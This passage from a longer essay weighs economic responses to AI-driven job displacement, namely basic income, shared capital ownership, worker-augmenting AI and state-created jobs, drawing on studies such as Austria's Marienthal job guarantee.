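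These findings are usually taken as a warning about dependence, but they also support basic income. A woman who received the payment in her own name would keep it after a divorce, so she would depend less on her husband. She would depend more on the state, though that is only loosely comparable to depending on a husband. A husband can stop sharing his money whenever he likes, while a government has to change a law that affects millions of voters. But she can leave a bad husband and find another, whereas a country she emigrated to might not pay newcomers.

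The Gulf states come closer to that kind of dependence. Their citizens relied on oil money through subsidies and, in many cases, public sector jobs. After the oil price crashed in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities. Chan and colleagues report that when the public objected, governments often restricted civic freedoms and increased repression.

But these governments were authoritarian before the crash, so their response cannot show that living on payments makes people lose their political rights. It does show that people who rely on the state can lose part of their support when its revenue falls, and that without a vote they may have no safe way to object. Revenue from AI could also fall, for instance if the most profitable companies moved abroad.

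### The power to refuse

Supporters of basic income reply that it makes people more independent. Widerquist argues that nobody is really free unless they can afford to refuse to work for others. Suppose a cleaner has a bullying manager and two weeks' savings. With a secure income, she can quit and take six months to find something better, and if many cleaners can do that, employers have to treat them better or pay them more. An unconditional payment does this better than unemployment benefit, which people may lose if they turn down a job or quit without good reason.

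The German trial is a limited test of this. Its recipients felt more in control of their lives but did not leave their jobs more often, perhaps because most were content where they were. Employers can respond to a threat to leave even if nobody leaves, but the trial was too small to produce that response.

The argument is strongest under uneven displacement, when employers still need most workers, and weakens as jobs become scarce. If 200 people apply for every vacancy, an employer can easily find someone else when a cleaner refuses the job. A basic income would still help a little, because fewer of the other 199 would be desperate enough to accept any terms. Once employers can use machines instead, workers have no job to refuse and a strike has no effect.

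People would keep some of their independence. A woman could still leave a violent partner, and a 25-year-old could move out of his parents' house. People could also campaign against the government without fear of being fired for it, and would have more time to do so. But they might not use that time for politics, given the apathy among the unemployed in Marienthal.

So a basic income would protect people more from particular employers and relatives than from the state that pays it. Liu's objection applies here too. She thinks people should help decide how firms use technology, through unions, employee ownership and changes to corporate law, and a payment gives them no such role.

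### Owning a share of the machines

A different response is to give people some of the capital that replaces them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that Drago and Laine later adapted for their series, argues that when AI replaces labour, people become less important to production, while factories and data centres become more important. Their owners would gain income and influence, which is why sharing ownership might matter.

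Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in productive assets, such as shares in a broad range of companies. A public wealth fund holds such assets collectively. It may pay each resident a dividend, as Alaska's does, or help finance the government, as Norway's does. Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by taxes on land and the value of companies, and OpenAI has more recently proposed a public wealth fund.

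These schemes all use the language of ownership, but they give people quite different rights.

| Arrangement | What determines the payment | How people could lose it | Influence over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | The government's budget | The government cuts it | Only through elections |
| Public fund that pays a dividend | The fund's returns and the rules for sharing them | Politicians change the rules or spend the fund | The fund's managers can vote its shares |
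| Personal shares | Company profits and dividend policy | The owner sells them, or they lose value | Each owner has a few votes |

A share has an advantage over a fixed payment because it can grow with the economy. If company profits rose by 7% a year, a dividend of 12,000 that kept pace would reach about 46,000 after 20 years, while a payment tied to prices would still buy what 12,000 buys today. But share prices can halve in a crash, and dividends can disappear, so people who live on dividends would need a guaranteed minimum.

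Ownership may also be harder to take away than a basic income. A government that confiscated ordinary people's shares would alarm large investors, who rely on the same property laws, but it could cut a basic income without threatening anyone's property. Courts and police enforce property rights, so shares still depend on the state, though less directly than payments do. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have seized property before.

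Alaska's dividend offers less protection than its reputation suggests. The money comes from capital, but politicians can cut the dividend much as they can cut any other payment. Residents don't own shares in the fund that they could sell or leave to their children. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017.

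Personal shares would avoid that problem, but people could sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply and ownership soon became concentrated. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their capital to start a business or pay for an emergency.

The size of the payments is another difficulty. Liu notes that Altman's fund was projected to pay only $13,500 a year after ten years, which she thinks is hardly enough to free people from having to work. Norway's fund, one of the largest in the world, holds more than $300,000 per Norwegian. If it paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $12,000. The United States would need a fund of around $100 trillion to match that amount per person, roughly three times the country's annual output. A fund could grow that large if AI made companies far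 more valuable, but it would have to acquire shares before most of the gains went to their present owners.

Workers also have a reason to demand a stake in capital soon, because they can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Their children might be in a weaker position. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that machines can raise wages even as labour's share of national income falls, but warns that democracy could become less stable if workers own little of the capital. It cites Norway as a country that avoided this kind of danger.

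Even a large stake would not necessarily give people control. If 300 million people owned equal shares in an AI company, none of them could change its policy alone, and most would probably never vote. The managers of a public fund could act for them, but citizens would then have to control the managers through the same political system whose reliability is in doubt. Ownership gives people another way to exert influence if elections become less effective, but they would have to organise to use it.

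### Would owners get more respect?

People who live on investments seldom face the suspicion that unemployed people do. A wealthy widow, for example, is not expected to apply for jobs. A dividend might therefore restore some of the esteem that a benefit payment does not, but part of the widow's standing comes from being richer than her neighbours, and an equal share for everyone would not give anyone that advantage.

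A universal dividend could remove some of the shame of being supported. Alaskans, for example, can regard theirs as their share of the state's oil, and people might come to see a basic income as their due in the same way. But neither payment would remove the expectation that people should work.

Altman hopes that an ownership share would make him feel part of what AI creates. That might be realistic for someone who follows the company and votes at its meetings. But millions of workers already own shares through their pension funds, and few could name the companies, let alone say that owning a small part of them makes them feel needed.

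## Can AI be built to make human work more valuable?

Basic income and shared ownership are meant to compensate people for losing their jobs. Supporters of augmentation want to prevent much of that loss by using technology to make workers' skills more productive or more widely useful. If they succeeded, premise 2 of the critics' argument would not come true for many people. AI would change their jobs, but they would keep the purpose, status and company that the jobs provide.

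### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A plumber fixes pipes, but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders parts and explains the problem to the customer. New technology can take over some of these tasks, help the plumber do them better, or create new ones. A machine can therefore be excellent at one task without eliminating the job.

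The effect on pay depends partly on which tasks machines take over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, distinguish expert tasks, which require training that few people have, from inexpert ones that almost anyone can do. The same task can be either, depending on the job, as proofreading is inexpert work for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. Workers must be able to do every task that machines haven't taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can get the job.

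Suppose a senior programmer earns $2,400 for a 40-hour week. Each feature takes her an hour to design and an hour to code, so she finishes 20 a week, and her employer in effect pays $120 for each. Her team then adopts a tool that takes over the coding, which is routine and easy for her, and she now finishes 40 a week. If the larger supply lowers the price of her work to $90 per feature, she earns $3,600, or 50% more, and spends the whole week on design, which few others can do. But if the price fell below $60, she would earn less than before despite producing twice as much.

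Her junior colleague earns $1,400 a week. Writing routine code is the hardest part of his job, and the reason their employer can't hire just anyone to do it. Once the tool writes that code, he is left with running tests and reporting the results, which most people could learn to do in a week. If jobs open to anyone pay $800 a week, his pay will fall towards that, though the firm may hire more people to do what he does.

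Autor and Thompson found this pattern in 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. For example, computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost skilled tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
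|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 (up 39%) | $12.43 (down 13%) |
| Number employed in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Number employed in 2018 | 1.11 million (down 32%) | 1.48 million (up 175%) |

Pay and employment moved in opposite directions in both jobs. Autor and Thompson think the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people could do the harder work that remained. They accept that it could also have fallen because employers needed fewer clerks once each could do more.

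This result is awkward for anyone who cares more about purpose than pay, because automation that made expertise more valuable also excluded people from jobs, while automation that made it less valuable opened jobs to many more. Jahoda thought almost any job provides the latent benefits. If she was right, more than 900,000 extra jobs counting stock may have done more for people's daily structure and company than higher pay did for a shrinking number of accounting clerks. But some of those jobs are grim. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) quotes an undercover worker in an Amazon warehouse who said in 2013, "we are machines, we are robots".

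### The case for "pro-worker" AI

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made an early case for augmentation, arguing that AI researchers put too much effort into copying human abilities. He imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their day, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but nothing like modern medicine. Most economic progress since then has come from doing new things, and he thinks people and machines can do far more of those together. The "trap" is that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them, and then have no way to demand a better arrangement.

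*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. It defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". The paper's five types of technology show that this definition is stricter than it sounds.

| What the technology does | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
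|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down |
| Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Up |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for experts |

Only technology that creates new tasks counts as clearly pro-worker. Technology that just makes people faster may also lower the price of what they produce, as it did for the senior programmer.

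Acemoglu and colleagues' real examples are less clear-cut. Schneider Electric has a tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults from photographs and reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for these workers, but they have no data on wages and acknowledge that experienced technicians might also face more competition.

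A Chinese delivery platform provides a better example. Its couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put couriers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back, and the gap in customer ratings between them and other couriers disappeared. They already knew how to do the job, and the chatbot removed the one obstacle to doing it well.

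The economist Joshua Gans complains that even after reading the paper, he isn't sure anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. His complaint is fair, because the definition depends on how a tool changes the value of people's skills, which is hard to know until employers have used it for some time. That makes the definition difficult to write into a law or a subsidy.

### Why firms might automate too much

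Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms might not buy tools that assist workers, even if the tools are useful. One is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays its technicians $40 an hour and their next-best job would pay $25. A machine that does their work for $35 an hour saves the firm $5. But if the technicians would produce $25 an hour in the other job, the economy as a whole loses, because it spends $35 to replace work that cost it only $25. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate to weaken it.

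Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups often depend on those companies as customers or buyers. Many AI researchers regard building a machine that surpasses people at everything as the field's highest goal. The American tax system also taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Brynjolfsson adds that an employer who dismisses workers does not pay for the harm to the rest of the town.

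These reasons are plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a shortage of pro-worker AI is anecdotal. Firms may buy less pro-worker AI because automation is more profitable even without these distortions. If so, steering firms away from automation would have a real economic cost.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. The most practical begins with health care and education, where the government already pays much of the bill. Public insurance covers 43% of American health spending, so officials could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. The government has steered technology this way before. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties, the share of American hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that a government can spread a technology quickly,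 but not that it can tell in advance which tools will make nurses more valuable.

Other proposals would build AI expertise in government, fund research and prizes, enforce competition law against dominant AI firms, and give workers a say in how employers use AI. Creators and employees would also get more control over the use of their work to train AI. Looser licensing rules would let nurses do some work now reserved for doctors, which would raise the standing of nurses partly by lowering that of doctors.

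The last proposal, equal taxes on labour and machines, is also relevant to how a basic income is funded. A payroll tax would make workers more expensive and so encourage automation, while a tax on capital would discourage it.

### Why being needed might be better than being paid

Like Bryson, Brynjolfsson thinks people are more secure when others need their work than when they live on payments that could stop. Autor and Thompson add that American politics treats workers as contributors with a right to make claims on society, and often treats jobless adults harshly. They fear that a democracy in which most people seem to be only claimants might not last long.

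Augmentation could also prevent much of the psychological harm. People who keep their jobs don't have to build a new routine or identity, and they have no reason to feel ashamed in front of neighbours who work. The experiment in the Rohingya camp supports this, since work improved people's wellbeing more than the same amount of money did. But it supports employment in general, and augmentation is only one way to provide jobs. Augmentation will do better than payments only if it keeps enough people in work and their jobs remain worth having. It also does little for people who are too ill to work or whom nobody hires.

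### Is AI replacing workers or assisting them?

So far, AI does not seem to have caused widespread job losses in the United States, but it may be making it harder for young people to start a career. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records of millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of displacement across the economy. But employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

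Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that AI replaces new graduates' book learning more easily than the tricks people pick up on the job. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI would then take over the expert tasks of juniors and the simpler tasks of their seniors.

AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. An earlier version of the study found that entry-level employment had fallen where AI mostly automates work but not where it mostly augments it, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites similar research, in which demand fell for occupations prone to automation and rose for those prone to augmentation. The skills required became simpler in the first group and more complex in the second. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which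 used a household survey, could not confirm the difference. It estimated that young people's relative employment was about 5% lower where AI automated work and less than 1% lower where AI complemented it, with a margin of error of around 15 percentage points on each figure.

AI may not explain the whole 19% gap either. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that part of the gap opened before generative AI spread, and that it shrinks when researchers account for education. Young workers in the same kinds of jobs also fell behind around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says AI's effect on jobs is actively debated, with some research pointing to higher employment in whole sectors.

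The reassuring findings about the wider economy are weak too. Meng and Chen report that employed Americans spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, a workforce of 160 million would have lost about 2 to 3.5 million jobs. They re-estimated two studies that had found no clear decline, and neither could rule out an effect that large. So AI may have mostly assisted workers so far, or it may already have replaced a few million of them.

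### The quality of the jobs that remain

AI can help people learn. Autor and Thompson cite research in which an AI tool helped inexperienced customer service agents master the job sooner. But people have to be hired before they can learn on the job, and firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and something like medical residencies to fill the gap. Some of this training would be unpaid, so a basic income would make it easier to afford.

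Similar software can either support workers or control them. One digital assistant, developed with an American social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, gives cleaners instructions for removing stubborn stains and uses a camera to check the finished job. Amazon's Flex app directs delivery drivers but also monitors and dismisses them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little in their technology and mainly in what the employer wants from them. They don't know which approach will be more profitable.

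In Colombia, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI to watch employees through cameras in their homes and send managers pictures of anyone who eats at their desk. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking workplace surveillance to poorer self-reported mental health. Workers watched this closely still have a timetable and plenty to do, but little autonomy. Soffia and colleagues think bad management can make even useful jobs feel useless, so AI could make people feel less useful even if they keep their jobs.

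Using AI at work does not seem to make people less worried about it. In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who used AI in their jobs thought it would reduce their future opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't use it. The users may have had jobs that were more exposed to AI.

Studies of AI at work mostly measure speed, pay and employment, so its effect on how meaningful people find their work is harder to judge. O'Neill and colleagues found that exposure to automation had spread from less satisfying jobs in the 2013 data to satisfying ones in the 2023 data, so there is more to lose. But different researchers produced the two datasets and measured exposure differently, which may account for some of the change. Measures of exposure also don't show which part of a job AI would take. A teacher might enjoy her work more if she no longer had to mark spelling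 tests, but less if pupils learned from a screen and she only kept order.

O'Neill and colleagues want machines to do the repetitive and dangerous tasks, leaving teaching, care, art and research to people. Firms have little reason to divide the work this way, because they save most by automating expensive tasks, which are often the skilled ones people are proud of. Even a worker whose pay rises may lose the part of the job she liked. The senior programmer in the example might have enjoyed writing code much more than planning it.

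### What if AI can do the whole job?

Augmentation may be only a stage on the way to automation. For a short time, a person and a computer working together could beat either one alone at chess and Go. Then the computers improved until the person had nothing to add. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service.

The same thing could happen in jobs where AI now seems to help. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a job at almost no cost, and each worker spends all their time on the other 10%. Each worker then produces ten times as much and may earn a great deal, but high pay doesn't mean the job is safe. Unless customers want ten times as much, employers need fewer workers, and once AI can do the last 10%, they need none.

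AI systems are getting better at working alone. O'Neill and colleagues report that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete with an 80% chance of success has been doubling about every seven months. If difficulty means the time a person would need, then at that rate AI that can do a one-hour task today would be followed in 21 months by AI that can do an eight-hour task. They caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. But by late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

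Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AI will usually be a better assistant than a replacement. An automatic system has to be nearly flawless, they argue, while an assistant can be useful even if it often makes mistakes, because an expert can correct it. Brynjolfsson pointed out in 2022 that he and his colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A radiologist, for instance, has 26 tasks besides reading scans, such as comforting a worried patient.

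Both replies are weaker now than when they were written. The count of occupations predates today's agents, and an agent that makes mistakes can still replace someone if it makes fewer costly ones than that person, or if it is cheap enough that one expert can check the work of many agents.

A law could require a radiologist to approve every scan, and she would keep her job and salary. But if the machine were right just as often without her, her approvals would make little difference to patients.

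A better reply is that technology creates work nobody can foresee. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues argue that such work helps offset automation because it requires new expertise, which earns higher pay. However, earlier machines could not learn the new tasks, so only people could do them. AI might learn a new task soon after people invent it, because it learns from examples, which Autor and Thompson consider its most important difference from older technology. New work also tends to go to people other than those who lost their jobs. Since 1980, much of it has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which many of the clerks and factory workers displaced by automation could not get.

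Acemoglu and colleagues also argue against planning only for a future in which AI surpasses people at everything. They believe that future is distant, but their argument does not depend on this. Even if augmentation lasted only ten years, millions of people would have ten more years of wages and of being needed, and governments would have more time to prepare. The main risk is that young people might spend years training for jobs that then disappear.

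### Where augmentation could work

Augmentation is most likely to succeed if displacement is uneven and employers still need most workers. Better tools could then make many people's skills more valuable, and policy could influence which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Even in this scenario, some workers would lose out, and recent graduates may already be doing so.

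If automation displaced many workers, AI that augments human work could make a minority more productive and more respected, while everyone else competed for the remaining jobs. Tools that let less expert people do skilled work would then be more useful than tools that help experts do more, because they would open jobs to more people. Those jobs might pay less, but a basic income, like a wage subsidy, would make low pay easier to accept.

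Augmentation cannot keep people employed if machines working alone do almost everything better and for less than a person can live on. Autor and Thompson think such a world would bring a crisis of purpose as well as of income and democracy. Their main proposal is to give everyone a share of capital from birth. People could still use AI to make films, learn languages or look after their parents, but hardly anyone would pay them to do it.

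## Should governments pay for work that the market no longer wants?

When no employer will pay for someone's labour, a government could top up wages, make companies hire people or create jobs itself. This appeals to critics of basic income because such a job might restore the routine, social contact and status that a payment doesn't provide. But the state would be paying people to give up their time for work that nobody else thought worth paying for.

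### When is a subsidy worth paying?

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) conclude that as machines get cheaper, society should let people stop working, starting with those who produce least and like their jobs least, and share out what the machines produce. Unproductive workers enjoy free time as much as anyone else, and society loses little when they stop working. Many welfare systems do the opposite and push the least productive people into jobs.

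Someone who has a basic income to live on and likes making chairs more than she minds the effort will make them whether or not anyone pays her. So the purpose people find in work is not in itself a reason to subsidise it. Korinek and Juelfs accept two other reasons. One is that a person's work may benefit others in ways that neither she nor her employer takes into account, for example by keeping colleagues company or making politics more stable. The other is that people may underrate what work does for them. A lonely man with no routine, for example, might turn down a job that would make him happier.

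Both effects can also work in the opposite direction, in which case a government should discourage work. Commuters slow each other down, people who compete for status lower other people's rank, and a man who works every weekend may be wrong to think he would be miserable at home.

Suppose a woman works in a café. Each hour earns her a wage of 4 and gives her enjoyment worth 3, but costs her 10 in effort and lost free time. She is 3 worse off for every hour she works, so she will stay home unless someone pays her at least 3 more. That payment is not itself a loss to society, because she gains what taxpayers lose (leaving aside the cost of collecting the tax). What matters is whether the hour creates more than it uses up. If her wage matches the value of what she produces, the total is:

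4 + 3 + benefit to others − 10

If her presence is worth 4 to other people, the total is +1 and the subsidy is worthwhile. If it is worth only 2, the total is −1 and she should stay home.

Korinek and Juelfs derive a formula for the best subsidy. With everything measured in money, it comes to:

subsidy = benefit to others + (true enjoyment − enjoyment the worker expects)

In the first case, the government would offer the woman 4, and she would accept because she needs only 3. In the second, it would offer 2, and she would refuse. The government doesn't have to know how much she dislikes the work, because she takes that into account when she decides. If her work did nothing for others but she underestimated how much she would enjoy it, expecting 3 when it would be 7, the right subsidy would again be 4.

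The government does have to know the other two numbers, how much work benefits society and how much workers underrate their jobs, and nobody has good estimates of either. Korinek and Juelfs point out that people disagree widely about what good work does for society, and that letting some impose their view on others could make people worse off. Whether workers underrate their jobs is just as uncertain. If Jahoda was right that people need the pressure of a wage, they underrate work a great deal. Jacobs's survey can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the workers who said they would quit were right about what they wanted or would regret quitting.

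The model also makes unpaid work look easier to find than it is. Making chairs takes only wood and tools, but many kinds of work, like the refugees' job in Bangladesh, need somebody to organise them and somebody who wants the result. For people who would enjoy such work, creating it would help more than raising the wage.

### Nostalgic jobs

Some paid work might survive without any subsidy because customers want a person to do it. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They think such jobs could keep wages high enough to live on only if three things are true:

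1. People can tell the difference between a human and a machine. A robot priest might make deliberate small mistakes to pass as human.
2. People still prefer the human when the machine does as well or better.
3. People have enough income, from wages or capital, to pay for each other's services.

The first condition seems the easiest to meet, at least for services people receive in person, and a law could require companies to label machines. A basic income would help meet the third, because it would give money to people who might spend it on a human barber or piano teacher.

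The second condition depends on the job. Korinek and Juelfs think it could seem "brutish" to insist on human drivers if driverless vehicles killed far fewer people, and they make a similar point about judges, whose decisions can be biased and inconsistent. A defendant facing ten years in prison has good reason to want the more accurate judge. But a dying man who asks for a priest may want another mortal at his bedside, however good the machine becomes. Nostalgic jobs are therefore most likely to last where the person's presence is part of the service. Nobody knows whether they could employ more than a small share of adults.

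Governments could create more of these jobs by requiring companies to hire. Korinek and Juelfs describe a rule under which a company must employ a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. If the penalty were $40,000 a year for each missing worker, a company would be willing to pay up to that much for someone who produced nothing. People would accept lower pay for a pleasant job, so the company would have a reason to make the job pleasant. But employees would know that the company had hired them to avoid a fine.

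### Why Korinek and Juelfs expect subsidies to be temporary

Korinek and Juelfs accept that governments may need to support jobs for people who want them while society adjusts, which could take a generation. In the long run, they believe people would be better off with a basic income and no requirement to work. They expect society to find cheaper and better ways to provide company, structure and meaning. They also want politicians to present the end of work as a retirement that humanity has earned.

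They call this a conjecture and have no data on it. One reason to agree with them, given by Chan and colleagues, is that many benefits of a job are unplanned by-products, so activities designed to provide those benefits might do it better. That is plausible for companionship and exercise, but less so for the sense of being needed, which may exist only as a by-product. Members of a volunteer fire brigade feel needed because there are fires to put out, and a club whose only purpose was to make its members feel needed would probably fail.

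### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Austria has tested whether state-created jobs can provide the benefits Jahoda listed. The test took place in Marienthal, where she first studied the loss of those benefits. From October 2020 to March 2024, Lower Austria's public employment service guaranteed a job to all residents of Gramatneusiedl (the municipality that includes Marienthal) who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

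Participants first had about eight weeks of compulsory training. They could refuse the job that followed without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted. Some went to ordinary employers, who got a wage subsidy. Most joined a new social enterprise, which employed carpenters, tailors and gardeners, among others. They earned at least the minimum wage set by collective agreement, about €1,500 a month in 2020. Staff fitted jobs to people's health and interests, and participants could propose projects of their own, such as restoring furniture or helping elderly residents. One 60-year-old, who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, worked with the local museum to document the history of Marienthal.

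Kasy and Lehner sorted the 62 initial participants into 31 pairs of similar people and randomly chose who in each pair would start first. The early group began work in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021, so a survey in February 2021 could compare people with guaranteed jobs with people still waiting. The survey measured Jahoda's five latent benefits and financial strain on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column of the table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the one observed.

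| Benefit | Score in the waiting group | Gain in the early group | Probability of such a gain by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition (status) | 0.62 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.05 | 17% |

The combined index rose by 0.11, an increase that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The evidence for the separate latent benefits is weaker than Kasy and Lehner's conclusion, which reports large gains in all five. Only 43 people answered these questions, and the gains in contact, purpose and time structure could each be due to chance. The index also includes financial strain, which improved most. The average gain across the five latent benefits alone was about 0.09.

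The gain for people who had jobs may be larger, because the early group was employed for only about half the days since the programme began. Kasy and Lehner estimate that employment had roughly twice the measured effect if the whole benefit came from having a job. General wellbeing rose too, but anxiety and depression did not clearly improve.

After April 2021 everyone in the experiment could have a job, so Kasy and Lehner compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. In February 2022 participants scored 0.13 higher on the combined index, a slightly larger gap than the year before. The benefits therefore lasted for at least a year while the programme continued. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because only 30% of the people approached in the other towns answered that survey, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl. It also can't show whether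 people kept the benefits once the guarantee ended.

### Was it the job or the money?

The experiment does not separate the effect of having a job from the effect of the wage. People in the early group had an average income of about €1,280 a month, while those still waiting had about €890, mostly from unemployment benefits. Kasy and Lehner argue that a difference of this size is unlikely to explain such large effects, and they cite research in which cash transfers did little for recipients' wellbeing.

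Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the rise in income was about 44%, close to the smallest rises in the German trial, which improved recipients' mental health for years. The Austrian participants were poorer than the German recipients and had been unemployed for a long time, so the money might have helped them either more or less than it helped the Germans. The extra money more plausibly reduced their financial strain than made them feel more recognised or more active, though people with money do go out more.

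A third group that received €1,280 a month without a job would have settled the question. The Rohingya experiment included people who received money without work, and they benefited less than the workers, but nobody has repeated that comparison in a rich country.

### What did the guarantee cost, and did it displace other jobs?

From 2020 to 2024, the authorities spent an average of €1,092 a month on each participant, counting both benefits and programme costs. In the comparison towns they spent €850, so the guarantee cost about 28% more. Up to the end of 2022, the extra cost was €388 a month and participants' extra income was €390. Giving people the same rise in cash would therefore have cost about as much, but it would not have funded work such as gardening and carpentry.

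Two things kept the programme's cost down. Austria already paid its long-term unemployed substantial benefits, and it saved that money whenever someone took a job. A country with meagre benefits would save less. Spending also fell after 18 months because more participants had moved into unsubsidised jobs. If the market no longer wanted their labour, they would have no such jobs to move to, and the state would have to keep paying.

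Economists often worry that guaranteed jobs will displace ordinary ones. For example, a subsidised gardener might take customers from a local firm, which would then dismiss its own gardener. Kasy and Lehner found no sign of this. Long-term unemployment fell to less than 1% of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point relative to a weighted average of similar towns. But roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well without a guarantee, so the data are too noisy to rule out some displacement.

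People who had recently lost their jobs found new ones faster in Gramatneusiedl than in the comparison towns, despite fears that people would stop looking for work once they knew a job awaited them after nine months.

A national scheme would be harder to run than a village one, because it would have to find useful work for several million people instead of a few dozen whom staff know by name. A parallel study by sociologists in Vienna, which Kasy and Lehner summarise, concluded that the benefits depended on purposeful work that suited each person's health and circumstances.

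A large scheme could also compete with basic income for funds. Howard (2005), a philosopher at the University of Maine, argues that a right to work must be something people choose freely, and that cutting the basic income to pay for it would conflict with that freedom. If the payment fell too low to live on, people would have to take the guaranteed job, which would turn the right into a duty.

### Public jobs on a larger scale

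Between 1933 and 1942, the United States' Civilian Conservation Corps gave temporary jobs to about 2.5 million young men from families on relief, mostly in unskilled work on public land, according to The Washington Times' *Civilian Conservation Corps*. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) traced these men through census, military and death records. Those who served longer grew taller, were healthier, lived longer and earned more over their lives. Chan and colleagues put the gain in lifespan at about a year. Just under ten months in the Corps raised lifetime earnings by 4.6% on average, according to NBER's *Long-Term Benefits of Experience in a Youth Employment Program* (2020).

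The Corps did not improve the men's employment or wages in the short term, so an evaluation that stopped after a few years would have missed the benefits. But it is hard to attribute those benefits to the work itself. The camps fed and housed men from poor families, and the men more likely grew taller because of good meals than because of conservation work. Men who stayed longer may also have been fitter already, although Aizer and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this. The higher earnings came from later employers, who would not exist if labour were obsolete.

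The Gulf states come closer to permanent public employment for all their citizens. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to Chan and colleagues. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees do. Their jobs have traditionally been secure and well paid, with light workloads, so the comparison is better evidence for the benefits of good jobs than for those of public employment. Still, it suggests that people can be content in work that the state provides largely as welfare.

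The side effects arose because these jobs were so much better than the alternatives. Many young citizens preferred to wait for a government post than take a private job, which kept youth unemployment high. When governments later tried to move citizens into private companies, people would not work for the wages on offer. A guarantee that pays only the minimum wage, as Austria's did, would tempt fewer people to wait. If private jobs had disappeared, waiting for a public one would do no harm, but citizens would depend on the state for their occupation as well as their income.

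### Can a job created for the worker give self-respect?

The philosopher Jon Elster doubted that a guaranteed job could give people self-respect. Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, sets out the objection in roughly these steps:

1. People's self-esteem depends largely on whether others value what they do.
2. Others value work mainly for what it contributes.
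3. Everyone knows that the state guarantees jobs because people need them, whether or not anyone wants the product.
4. If the product is worth little, or less than the job costs, others will see the job as a handout.
5. So the job cannot give the self-esteem it was meant to provide.

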